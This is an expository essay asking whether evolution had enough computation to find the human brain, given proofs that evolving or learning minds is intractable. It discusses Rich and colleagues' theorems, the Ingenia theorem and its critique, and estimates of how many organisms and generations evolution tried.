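# Whether evolution had enough computation to find the brain by an intractable search

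## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The human brain is a product of biological evolution, which has run on Earth for roughly three and a half to four billion years. Some researchers who apply the theory of computation to the mind argue that finding a system with human-level cognition, whether by searching among designs or by learning from data, is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) makes this claim about artificial systems, arguing that it is computationally infeasible to create an AI that behaves like a human "under all circumstances". Yet evolution produced human minds without foresight, so either the argument or the usual picture of what evolution had to work with needs revising.

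In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues ask a similar question about life as a whole: what algorithm could have produced it in "a mere three and a half billion years"? The brain is a narrower case, but it is harder to explain because some theorists offer formal proofs that the search for it is hard.

### Evolution as a search

In computer science, a search needs candidates, a way of proposing new ones, and a test. In evolution, the candidates are genotypes, an organism's full set of genes. New genotypes arise through mutation, which alters a gene, and recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents into one offspring. The test is reproduction, because if the bearers of a genotype leave more offspring than their rivals, their genes become more common in the next generation. One organism, born with one genotype and tested by survival and reproduction, counts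 as one trial.

In *Sex as an Algorithm*, Livnat and Papadimitriou compare this with local search, a family of methods that computer scientists developed in the 1950s. One application is the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Local search starts with a random tour, changes two or three of its legs, keeps the new tour if it is shorter, and stops when no such change helps. The result may be only a local optimum, which is better than every tour close to it but can be much worse than the best. Programmers therefore repeat the procedure from many random starts, or let it occasionally accept a longer tour so that it can escape a local optimum. In the 1970s John Holland proposed genetic algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and both mutate and recombine them.

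Livnat and Papadimitriou report a general impression that genetic algorithms do worse in practice than plain local search, whereas in nature recombination is almost universal and species that never exchange genes are rare and tend to die out. Part of the problem is that sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, since a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. In their models, evolution without sex favours the single best combination of gene variants, while evolution with sex favours variants that do tolerably well in many combinations. So most complex animals, including all the sexually reproducing ancestors of humans, did not evolve as a single lineage that improved steadily by keeping its best individual so far.

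Evolution also has no fixed goal. Livnat and Papadimitriou list what evolution optimizes, "if anything", as an unsolved question. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* describes evolution as a gigantic search algorithm but says that it does not strictly provide solutions. "The search for the brain" is a description people give afterwards to a process that tested each organism only on whether it reproduced where it lived. The lack of a goal makes finding the brain look harder, because nothing steered evolution towards a mind, but also easier, because evolution did not have to produce one particular brain and many other outcomes might have counted as minds.

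### Tractable, intractable and feasible

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, written n. In the travelling salesman problem, n is the number of cities. Suppose one method takes n³ steps and another takes 2ⁿ.

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
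| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For a problem of size 10, the n³ and 2ⁿ methods take about the same number of steps. For a problem of size 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes the n³ method in a thousandth of a second and the 2ⁿ method in about forty trillion years. Faster hardware barely helps the 2ⁿ method, because doubling the machine's speed lets it handle a problem only one unit larger in the same time.

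A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³. It is intractable if no method does. A problem of a particular size is feasible if the available resources are enough to solve it. An intractable problem can therefore be feasible at some sizes. For example, a problem whose best method takes 2ⁿ steps is intractable, but it is feasible at n = 50 because the same machine gets through 2⁵⁰ steps in about thirteen days, as the middle row of the table shows.

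The reverse can also happen, at least in theory. Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though the first is exponential and the second polynomial. Theorists accept this because such methods rarely turn up, and polynomial growth has matched efficiency in practice often enough for them to trust it as a test.

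Intractability is a claim about an infinite family of problems of growing size, but evolution on Earth faced only one of them, once, in finding the brain. The claim about the family doesn't logically imply anything about that one problem. Aaronson lists this first among the common criticisms of complexity theory, and he answers the criticisms in general by saying that, even though they have merit, they don't entitle anyone to dismiss an inconvenient result. Whoever rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption fails. Someone who thinks the problem was small enough for evolution to solve therefore needs to estimate how large it was and how much computation evolution had available.

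Hardness proofs usually show that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as anyone can check a finished Sudoku. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would yield one for all of those problems. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it; this is the P versus NP question. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* defines "NP-hard" as having no polynomial-time algorithm, which follows only if P and NP differ. This makes little practical difference, because that assumption is so widely accepted.

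The worst case is the hardest instance of a problem at a given size. An NP-hardness proof shows that a method must fail, or run very slowly, on some instances, but these may be very different from the instance at hand. Aaronson replies that theorists also study average cases, and that almost all of them believe some problems in NP are hard on average too. But he concedes that "structured" and "normally arising" instances are hard to define. Without a definition, nobody can say whether evolution's instance was typical.

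The difficulty of an instance can also depend on the method used to solve it. Aaronson's example is the statement that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon per hole. A person sees this at once, but standard logic-solving programs, given the statement as a formula, try one placement after another for an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms can do no better. Natural selection is also one method among many, so an instance that is hard for it may not be hard for others.

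### Running a mind and finding one

"A mind is intractable" can mean that running a mind takes a lot of computation or that finding one does. A mind could be hard to find even if it were easy to run, just as a lock with twenty dials takes seconds to open for someone who knows the combination but more than a lifetime for someone who has to guess it.

Aaronson reaches the distinction through the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Any such conversation is finite, and he allows it a generous 10²⁰ bits. A program could therefore pass in principle by using a table that lists every possible conversation so far and the reply to give next. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so passing the test is not absolutely impossible for a computer. Anyone who thinks a machine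 could never pass has to argue that it would need too many resources. One could conjecture, Aaronson writes, that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that no program could do much better than the table.

In a footnote to that conjecture, he credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the alternative that an efficient program for passing the test may exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, though maybe not with a program that humans "could ever write".

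Kalai's version is the one that raises a puzzle about evolution. Running a brain evidently takes only feasible resources, since every living person has one, with roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions between them) by Aaronson's estimate. But that doesn't tell us how much computation it took to find the brain. If finding such a system takes exponential resources for any searcher, then evolution either used those resources or avoided needing them in some way that has to be explained. Aaronson does not discuss evolution in the footnote, and he presents the idea there as speculation, not a theorem. He thinks there is little prospect of proving an astronomical lower bound on the resources needed either to run the program or to write it.

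Evolution had to find genomes that grow brains able to learn, which is less than finding a finished adult mind. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) accordingly asks for the minimum resources needed to evolve an agent that can learn a given set of goals efficiently, starting with no information about the environment. The paper cites estimates of 200 to 800 million bits for the useful information in the human genome, but adds that the smallest algorithm with a human's capacity to learn could be much larger or smaller. The size of what evolution had to find is therefore uncertain.

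### Gödel's doubt and Aaronson's reply

The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the problem in a 1972 letter to Hao Wang, which Aaronson quotes. Gödel called mechanism in biology "a prejudice of our time" and expected a mathematical theorem to help refute it. The theorem would show that the laws of physics, starting from a random distribution of elementary particles, are as unlikely to produce a human body within geological time as the atmosphere is to separate by chance into its components.

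Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, but he admires the phrase about geological time. Gödel asked whether physics could assemble a human body in the time available, not whether it could ever do so, since given exponential time it could. Aaronson makes the same point about the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Tornadoes might eventually do it, but the number needed would grow exponentially with the number of parts. Evolutionary processes, by contrast, often find good solutions in simulations after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of variables, and theorists have proved this for some cases.

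Some evolutionary searches are fast, but that does not show that the one leading to the brain was. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has built a mathematical account of what can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, but in Aaronson's judgement it is "nowhere close" to calculating whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to emerge from the primordial soup. He also thinks complexity theory could not prove anything like Gödel's theorem, even if Gödel were right, because it is so hard to prove that a task needs a great deal of computation. He wrote that in 2011, and such proofs may get easier. But even a proof that P and NP differ would do little to settle this question, because it would not show which problem evolution faced or how large the instance was.

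In a footnote to the passage, Aaronson allows that one might prove that natural selection needs exponential time to produce some function without proving that every algorithm does. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) works along these lines. In its models, the time a population needs to find a gene sequence with a new function is, in many settings, exponential in the length of the sequence, even when selection favours changes towards the target over a broad region. These models show that selection is not always fast just because it is cumulative, but they don't establish whether the ancestors of humans faced such a setting.

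Gödel's theorem would also have to cover the origin of life, because he started from scattered particles. The question about the brain can start with living cells already under selection.

### Three readings of the brain's existence

If the search was tractable, the computation needed to find a brain grew polynomially with the brain's complexity, however that is measured. The proofs of intractability, if sound, would then apply to a different problem or to instances that evolution did not face. We would expect most intermediate stages to have helped the animals that had them, because selection can keep only what is useful at the time. We would also expect elaborate nervous systems to have arisen in separate lineages. A somewhat more capable brain should have taken somewhat more computation to find, and other searches with comparable feedback should make steady progress.

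Another reading is that the search was intractable in general but feasible once, like the 2⁵⁰ steps that take thirteen days. This holds only if evolution used at least as many trials or operations in total as the exponential search requires at the size of the human brain. If the search takes 2ⁿ steps, each unit added to n doubles the number of steps. This reading therefore predicts that a slightly more complex target would have been out of reach, and that a searcher limited to far fewer steps should fail unless it has a better method. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) comes near this view when it calls the brain an example of "a brute force approach to intelligence" because of how evolution optimized it. The phrase is loose, since brute force in the strict sense tries candidates without using the results of earlier trials, and selection does use them.

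The remaining possibility is that the search succeeded through luck or unusual help. If it was luck, most planets with the same amount of computation would have produced nothing like a human mind, and we would expect at least one step toward it to have happened only once on Earth, after a long wait. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), a paper on evolutionary algorithms, quotes a warning that if producing intelligence reliably meant simulating evolution on vast numbers of planets, the computation required could be many orders of magnitude greater than a single Earth's history suggests. The success on Earth is weak evidence against this, because only planets where the search succeeded have anyone to ask the question.

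Apart from luck, evolution could have had help from the fitness landscape, which assigns each genotype its reproductive success and counts genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. On some landscapes, small improvements lead a long way. On others, populations get stuck on local peaks, which are genotypes fitter than all their neighbours, or wander over flat regions where selection has no fitness differences to act on. *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) separates the problem space, which shapes what might happen, from the dynamics of what does happen. The landscape belongs to the problem space, and mutation and selection belong to the dynamics. Whether a search is tractable depends on both.

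A helpful landscape is therefore compatible with the tractable reading, and may be the reason it is true. Whether it is depends on how far the help extends. If landscapes for nervous systems are generally helpful, and stay helpful as the systems grow more complex, then the landscape makes the search tractable. If the path to the human brain happened to be smooth while most paths to comparable minds are not, then evolution was again lucky, in the landscape rather than the mutations, because it met an easy instance of a hard problem.

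## The proofs that finding a mind is intractable, applied to evolution

An animal that always chose the best available action would have to solve an intractable problem. Several schools of cognitive science reply that animals avoid this problem because evolution has given them methods of deciding that take less computation and work well enough. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) concludes that this reply moves the difficulty from the animal to evolution, which has to find those methods.

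They consider three theories. According to the adaptive toolbox theory, the mind is a collection of heuristics, which are simple rules, such as expecting the famous tennis player to win, that each suit particular circumstances. According to massive modularity, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each of which uses only a little of the available information. Resource-rationality is the view that people make the best use they can of limited computing power. All three rely on evolution to supply the rules or modules. Lieder and Griffiths, who defend resource-rationality, write that for most decisions evolution has already found a good way of deciding.

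### The task left to evolution

Rich and colleagues turn evolution's task into a formal problem, which has these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| S | the situations an animal can meet |
| R | its possible internal representations of them, written as strings of bits |
| p | perception, which assigns each situation a representation |
| A | the possible actions |
| m | a value function, which scores actions in a situation from 0 to 1 |
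| 𝒞 | the class of architectures allowed, for example all adaptive toolboxes |
| v_min and d_max | the lowest acceptable average score and the highest acceptable cost |

An architecture C is a rule or set of rules that turns representations into actions. The task is to find one in the class 𝒞 for which the average of m(C(p(s)), s) over all situations s is at least v_min and the cost is at most d_max. The threshold v_min can be any number above zero, so the animal need not be especially good. The task takes perception, p, as given, and having to evolve it too could only make the task harder.

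The theories differ in the class 𝒞. A toolbox is a single decision rule that is quick to compute and reads only a few bits of each representation. A modular mind has many rules that each read only a few bits, though together they may read the whole representation. Rich and colleagues cap the number of modules so that a mind can't be a giant table with a separate module for every few situations. Resource-rational minds differ in the resources they use. A classically rational mind, which all three theories reject as a model of real animals, always takes the action with the highest expected value.

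### Why the search is hard

The proofs use reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another. Rich and colleagues illustrate it with a parent who can easily turn any scheduling task into a map-colouring puzzle, and the coloured map back into a schedule. If a child could colour every map quickly, the parent could schedule everything quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so map colouring must be NP-hard too.

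For minds, the proofs start from a known NP-hard problem, Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Given a set of items and a list of triples drawn from them, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once.

This puzzle can turn up in the design of a mind. Suppose an animal can meet thirty dangerous situations, in which it should flee, and one safe situation, in which it should stay. There are sixty possible warning signs, and the animal can attend to only ten. Each sign appears in exactly three of the dangerous situations and never in the safe one. Ten signs can reveal all thirty dangers only if no two signs appear in the same situation, so choosing the signs is an exact cover problem. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten signs from sixty. If there were 300 dangers and 600 signs, and the animal could attend to 100 signs, there would be about 10¹¹⁶ ways.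 A method that quickly designed the right animal for every environment of this kind would also solve every exact cover problem quickly.

Rich and colleagues prove that such translations exist for adaptive toolboxes, massively modular minds and resource-rational minds. Evolving any of these is therefore intractable, assuming P ≠ NP.

### A mind that is easy to find and hard to run

They also prove that evolving a classically rational mind is tractable. A single program works in every environment. It scores every combination of actions and possible situations, then takes the best action. The program's length stays the same however complicated the environment becomes, so it doesn't become harder to evolve. But it would think impossibly slowly, and minds that think quickly are hard to evolve in this model.

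The result depends on ignoring how long the animal takes to think. Rich and colleagues penalize thinking time only in the resource-rational architectures, so under any other architecture an animal that needed a billion years for each decision would count as a success. Real selection would eliminate it. A program of fixed length may also be very hard to find. If it were 1,000 bits long, a search that learned nothing from its failures would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The search counts as tractable because that number does not grow with the environment, but it could not be completed on any planet. Rich and colleagues allow that classical rationality may have been unable to evolve for other reasons, and they present the theorem only as evidence that the rival theories are no more tractable.

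The theorems show that making a mind easier to find can make it harder to run, because the animal must do whatever work evolution does not do in advance. Rich and colleagues think it unlikely that evolution did all of this work. They find it more plausible that evolution prepared cognition to work out its own strategies flexibly, which fits a genome that grows a brain able to learn. Such a genome would have to be simple enough to find, and the brain fast enough to run. None of their theorems shows whether this combination is tractable.

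They suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that animals can solve, and that it may be friendly to evolution as well as to cognition. They acknowledge that this is not yet an explanation. The suggestion resembles the idea of a helpful fitness landscape, but nobody can test it without specifying which features of the world help.

### Whether gradual change makes the search easier

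*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that adapting a toolbox is NP-hard. Its proof started from a different covering problem, which is to choose a few points in a network so that every other point is next to a chosen one. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether conditions closer to real evolution would remove the difficulty.

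In the 2019 version, each situation is a pattern of events that are present or absent. A heuristic is a list of cues, each paired with an action, and the animal takes the action for the first cue that applies. A toolbox contains several heuristics and another list that selects among them. Its score is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. With ten actions and ten events, there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. With forty events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ elementary particles in the universe.

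The proof that the search is hard has to come from the reduction, not from these numbers. As Rich and colleagues point out, some exponentially large spaces have a structure that lets an algorithm search them efficiently. The proof holds for any required score above zero. The search stays hard even when the toolbox contains only one heuristic, so the difficulty comes from fitting the rules to the environment, not from how elaborate the rules are.

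Finding a good toolbox is intractable even when we consider only environments where one exists. Suppose a fast method worked in all of those environments. We could run it on any environment and check the result. If the result was a good toolbox, we would know that one exists, and if it was anything else, we would know that none does. The method would therefore also solve the general problem, which is intractable. So the existence of good solutions does not guarantee that evolution could find them.

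A more natural objection is that evolution never had to design a mind from nothing. Animals inherited working minds from their parents, and their environments usually changed slowly. Rich and colleagues therefore consider an animal that already has a good toolbox when a single event, situation or action changes. They prove that updating the toolbox is still NP-hard, even if a good new one exists. If a fast updating method existed, one could build a toolbox for any environment in polynomial time by starting with a trivial environment, adding one piece at a time, and updating the toolbox after each addition.

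Their explanation for the result is that a small change in the environment can require changes throughout the toolbox. A search that accepts only small improvements may therefore get stuck at a local peak far below the required score.

Of these results, this one bears most directly on evolution. If the toolbox for the finished environment is hard to find, at least one of the updates leading to it must be hard, but all the others may be easy. The theorem rules out a fast method that can follow every possible sequence of small changes. It doesn't establish how common the hard changes are, or whether the ancestors of humans faced any.

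### Randomness and luck

Rich and colleagues argue that the limits of tractable computation apply to evolution even though mutation is random and evolution does not aim at anything. They already treat evolution as a randomised process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and they argue that random search can't escape these limits. Nor, in their view, does adding cultural evolution help, because the limits apply to any mixture of such processes.

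The argument depends on a second widely held conjecture, P = BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a method using random choices can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If the conjecture is true, randomness may make a method faster or simpler, but it never makes an intractable yes-or-no problem tractable. A form of evolution that reliably produced good toolboxes in polynomial time would then imply that P = NP.

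This is a good answer to the claim that randomness makes evolution reliable, but it does not rule out a single lucky success. In the example of the warning signs, if ten suitable signs exist, an animal that picks ten at random has at least one chance in about 75 billion of getting them right. It has that chance even in an environment where no efficient method would find the answer.

Rich and colleagues reject luck as an explanation. They write that if a coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, one should ask whether it was made to land that way before attributing the result to chance. Likewise, an evolutionary explanation should identify a process that tends to produce the outcome. They add that getting lucky once would not have been enough, because the environment kept changing and each change required another update.

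The coin argument gives a good reason to look for something that made the outcome likely, though it can't show that such a thing exists. The point about repeated luck is weaker, because it assumes that each change is hard to adapt to, but the theorem proves this only for some changes. A lineage might have needed exceptional luck once or a few times, and adapted to the other changes by ordinary selection.

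### One history instead of every environment

The theorems rule out a method that succeeds in every environment. Evolution doesn't contradict them, because it often fails. Most lineages never evolved anything like a human mind, and many lineages died out when their environments changed.

Another, formal reason the theorems can't settle a single case is that only an infinite family of instances can be intractable. For any one environment, however complicated, some program has the right answer already written into it and finishes almost at once, but no program of fixed length can store all the answers for an infinite family. Evolution faced one instance, so we can ask only how many steps its own procedure needed, and no NP-hardness proof gives that number.

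A small change to the requirements can also make a hard problem easy. In the example above, the animal had to manage with ten signs, the smallest number that could possibly work. Suppose instead that it can use more, and that it adds them one at a time, always choosing the sign that reveals the most dangers it still misses. If ten suitable signs exist, this procedure never needs more than eighteen to cover all thirty dangers. Each added sign helps immediately, so selection could follow such a path. An animal with a slightly larger brain would therefore not have to solve the hard problem of finding ten signs that cover everything.

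Allowing more signs than the minimum doesn't always make the problem tractable. If signs can appear in any number of situations, no polynomial-time method always stays within a fixed multiple of the smallest number of signs, unless P = NP. Rich and colleagues report that when people expect a change to the formal problem to make it tractable, a minor change to the proof usually shows that it doesn't. Whether extra capacity would have helped evolution depends on how the useful signs overlapped in real environments.

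Rich and colleagues accept that the hardness results may come from combinations of conditions that never arise in practice. But they argue that the purpose of a hardness proof is to show that a theory is incomplete, so that its defenders can state which environments they mean and prove that adaptation is tractable in those. This is a reasonable demand to make of a theory of cognition. For evolution, it means that the claim that real environments are easier remains a guess until someone identifies the structure that makes them easier. The claim that evolution's search was intractable is equally unproven.

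### The Ingenia theorem

A later proof concerns machines that learn from human behaviour. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under highly idealised conditions.

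Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and a human's behaviour in it. She has to find a program no longer than some limit K that chooses suitable behaviour more often than chance. The program's advantage over chance may shrink as the situations grow larger, but no faster than one over some polynomial in their size. Her probability of finding such a program may also shrink, subject to the same kind of limit. The theorem is that no tractable method can do even this.

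The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Earlier work had shown that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a learning method that worked on all data, she could solve the problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So no such method can be tractable.

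Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of D. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time. The theorem therefore shows that no tractable method can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned from examples. Human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. For instance, a human chess player's moves follow the rules of chess.

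Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would apply to tasks that computers can learn. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, though neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would apply equally to telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. Guerzhoy compares this with declaring one particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class of logic puzzles is NP-hard, when that puzzle might belong to a special type that a computer solves quickly.

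One possible defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, so there must be some human behaviour that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small and that people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Learning may be much easier if the examples include those steps. If the examples omit something essential, such as a secret key, prediction is impossible, but only for the uninteresting reason that necessary information is missing.

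Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The closest to a reply is the earlier argument about toolboxes, that anyone who appeals to the structure of the real world should specify that structure. But Guerzhoy argues only that the proof fails to show that learning human behaviour is intractable. Asking him to specify the structure would be fair if he had claimed that such learning is tractable.

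### Whether the same objection protects evolution

The objection applies almost unchanged to the theorems about evolution. Those theorems concern arbitrary environments, but the ancestors of humans lived in a particular series of environments, which were full of regularities and all governed by the same physics. Nobody has shown whether adapting to that series was hard or easy, so the objection removes an argument against the tractable reading but doesn't provide one for it.

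The Ingenia theorem applies even less to evolution than the toolbox results do. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to imitate, and it did not have to reproduce human behaviour in particular, since any mind that helped its owner leave offspring would have sufficed. So even a theorem corrected to cover the real distribution of human behaviour would show only how hard it is to copy humans from examples, which is a different problem from evolving minds of some kind.

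Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the existence of humans to argue against the belief that human-level language is intractable to produce. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one we observe only because we could not exist where it didn't happen. He thinks doubting that P ≠ NP is clearly better than believing in such an event.

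This leaves out two possibilities. The general problem may be intractable while the instance on Earth was easy, which is the same distinction that undermines the Ingenia theorem. Or the instance may have been hard but small enough for evolution to solve with the computation it had. Both possibilities are compatible with P and NP being different, and neither needs an exponentially unlikely event. The human brain is therefore very weak evidence that P = NP. It is stronger evidence against the combination of claims that Guerzhoy has in mind: that producing a mind takes exponential work on the actual instance, that no planet could do that much work, and that luck played no part.

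van Rooij and colleagues confine their practical conclusion to AI systems created "in the short-run", which they call decoys at best. van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the field's history of mistaking artifacts for minds. Evolution had billions of years, but if the computation required doubles with each unit of problem size, a searcher with four billion years can handle a problem only 28 units larger than a searcher working at the same speed for ten years can, so the longer search succeeds only where the shorter one had already come close.

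## How many organisms and generations evolution tried

Whether evolution could have completed an exponential search depends on how many trials it had, where each organism is one trial. There have been up to 10⁴⁰ trials if every cell that ever lived counts as one, but only billions if the count starts when the ancestors of humans split from those of chimpanzees.

### All the cells that have ever lived

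Nearly all organisms are single cells, so the number of cells that have ever lived is the largest number of trials evolution could have had. In a 2023 study, the earth scientist Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated that number at between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰. They first estimated, partly from oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits, that organisms have taken up about 10²⁰ tons of carbon from air and water since life began. They then converted carbon into cells using the modern ratio of cells to carbon. At today's rate of about 200 billion tons a year, organisms would take up 10²⁰ tons in only 500 million years. Life is at least 3.8 billion years old, so it must have taken up carbon much more slowly for most of its history.

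A simpler calculation gives a similar total. About 10³⁰ cells are alive now. If that many had always been alive and each had lasted a year, the total would be 3.8 × 10³⁹. It would be about 10³⁹ if the average lifespan were four years, and about 10⁴⁰ if it were four and a half months. Actual lifespans vary much more. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* estimates that cells in mats of microbes on land divide about five times a day, while some cells buried in deep sediment go for years without dividing.

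A tenfold error in the number of trials makes little difference to whether an exponential search was feasible. For a search that takes 2ⁿ trials, it changes the largest feasible n by only about three.

Only animals have nervous systems, so the survival of a bacterium doesn't test one. But early cells did evolve some of the parts that neurons use, such as the ion channels that carry nerve signals, and animals inherited them.

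### Animals and vertebrates

Most animals are nematodes, tiny worms that typically have a few hundred neurons. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019) estimates from 6,759 soil samples that 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them live in the world's soils. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023) estimates that there are only about 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, such as mites and springtails. If nematodes make up 80% of all individual animals, as *Comparison of Life Traits in Two Bacterivorous Nematodes* suggests they may, there are a little over 5 × 10²⁰ animals in total.

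How many animals have ever lived depends on how fast this population turns over, which is uncertain because some nematodes live longer and reproduce more slowly than others. If 5 × 10²⁰ animals were alive at any time in the past 500 million years, and the population replaced itself between once and twenty times a year, the total would be between 2.5 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ animals, or at most about one for every 200 million cells.

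Almost all of these animals lived on branches that do not lead to humans. A useful mutation in a nematode can't spread to fish, because the two do not interbreed. All of these animals count as trials if the question is how likely some animal lineage was to evolve a mind, because every lineage had a chance. But only the populations that human ancestors belonged to count if the question is how selection improved those ancestors' brains.

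The number of vertebrates is harder to estimate, since most are small fish that nobody has counted. A standing population of 10¹⁵, which is little more than a guess, would give 5 × 10²³ vertebrates over 500 million years if it turned over once a year. That count leaves out the young that die early. Mergeay (2024), in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, notes that an Atlantic cod can produce more than 30 million offspring, while a black rhinoceros has fewer than ten. If the population is stable, only about two of a cod's offspring survive to breed. With ten thousand fertilised eggs for every fish that grew up, the count would rise to 5 × 10²⁷. Most of these extra trials had little to do with brains, because an egg that gets eaten dies before its brain develops.

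### Since the split from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees already had large, complicated brains when the two lineages split, so the trials since then cover only the last part of the search. The number of generations is the time since the split divided by the average age of parents. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Generation Length* reports an older date, 7 to 8 million years ago, from a study that used genetic parentage tests to find the average age of parents in chimpanzees and gorillas. The average for chimpanzees was 24.6 years.

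Dividing 7 to 8 million years by 24.6 years per generation gives between 285,000 and 325,000 generations. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* gets 350,000 by assuming 7 million years and 20 years per generation. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* notes that researchers often use 15 to 20 years for the common ancestor, although one reconstruction gives 26.3. The most extreme combinations of these figures would give about 210,000 or 530,000 generations. These combinations are unlikely because geneticists estimate the date of the split from the mutations that have built up, and if generations were longer, the same number of mutations would usually imply an older split. About 3 × 10⁵ generations is a reasonable estimate.

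Geneticists often estimate the effective size of the human population before people left Africa at about 10⁴. Over 3 × 10⁵ generations, that gives 3 × 10⁹ trials, less than half the number of people alive today. This is often the most useful count of trials, but it is smaller than the number of births because effective size is not a count of individuals.

### Effective and actual population size

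Gene variants become more or less common partly by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This process, called genetic drift, is faster in small populations. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. In the idealised population, every individual has the same chance of becoming a parent.

Real populations usually drift faster than expected from their size, mainly because a few individuals produce a large share of the young. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives an example with ten parents and 75 offspring. One parent has 50 of the offspring, another has 19, and the other eight have six between them. The effective size of this population is 2. An unequal sex ratio also lowers the effective size, but only a very unequal one makes much difference.

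Changes in population size widen the gap, because drift over many generations depends mostly on the generations with the smallest populations. In another of Waples's examples, a population numbers 200, 100, 30, 400 and 1,000 in five successive generations. The ordinary average is 346, but the harmonic mean, which determines the long-term rate of drift, is 96. The number of trials depends on the ordinary average, so an estimate based on drift would miss most of them.

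Mergeay cites an average ratio across species of about one to ten between effective population size and the number of adults. At that ratio, an effective size of 10⁴ means 10⁵ adults, and 3 × 10⁵ generations come to 3 × 10¹⁰ adults. If half of all children died before adulthood, there were 6 × 10¹⁰ births. *Genetic Evidence of Geographical Groups among Neanderthals* gives a population of 25,000 to 200,000 people in the Upper Palaeolithic, which suggests that 10⁵ adults is at least plausible. A total between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ births seems likely.

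Even the upper end of that range is not large for a blind search. The small design problem described earlier, choosing ten warning signs out of sixty, has about that many candidates.

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives a much larger total, 117 billion births of *Homo sapiens* alone. But only about 9 billion of those births came before 8000 BCE, and people already had modern brains by then. The 9 billion figure may also be too high, since it is based on 80 births a year per 1,000 people, about twice what the bureau calls a high birth rate today.

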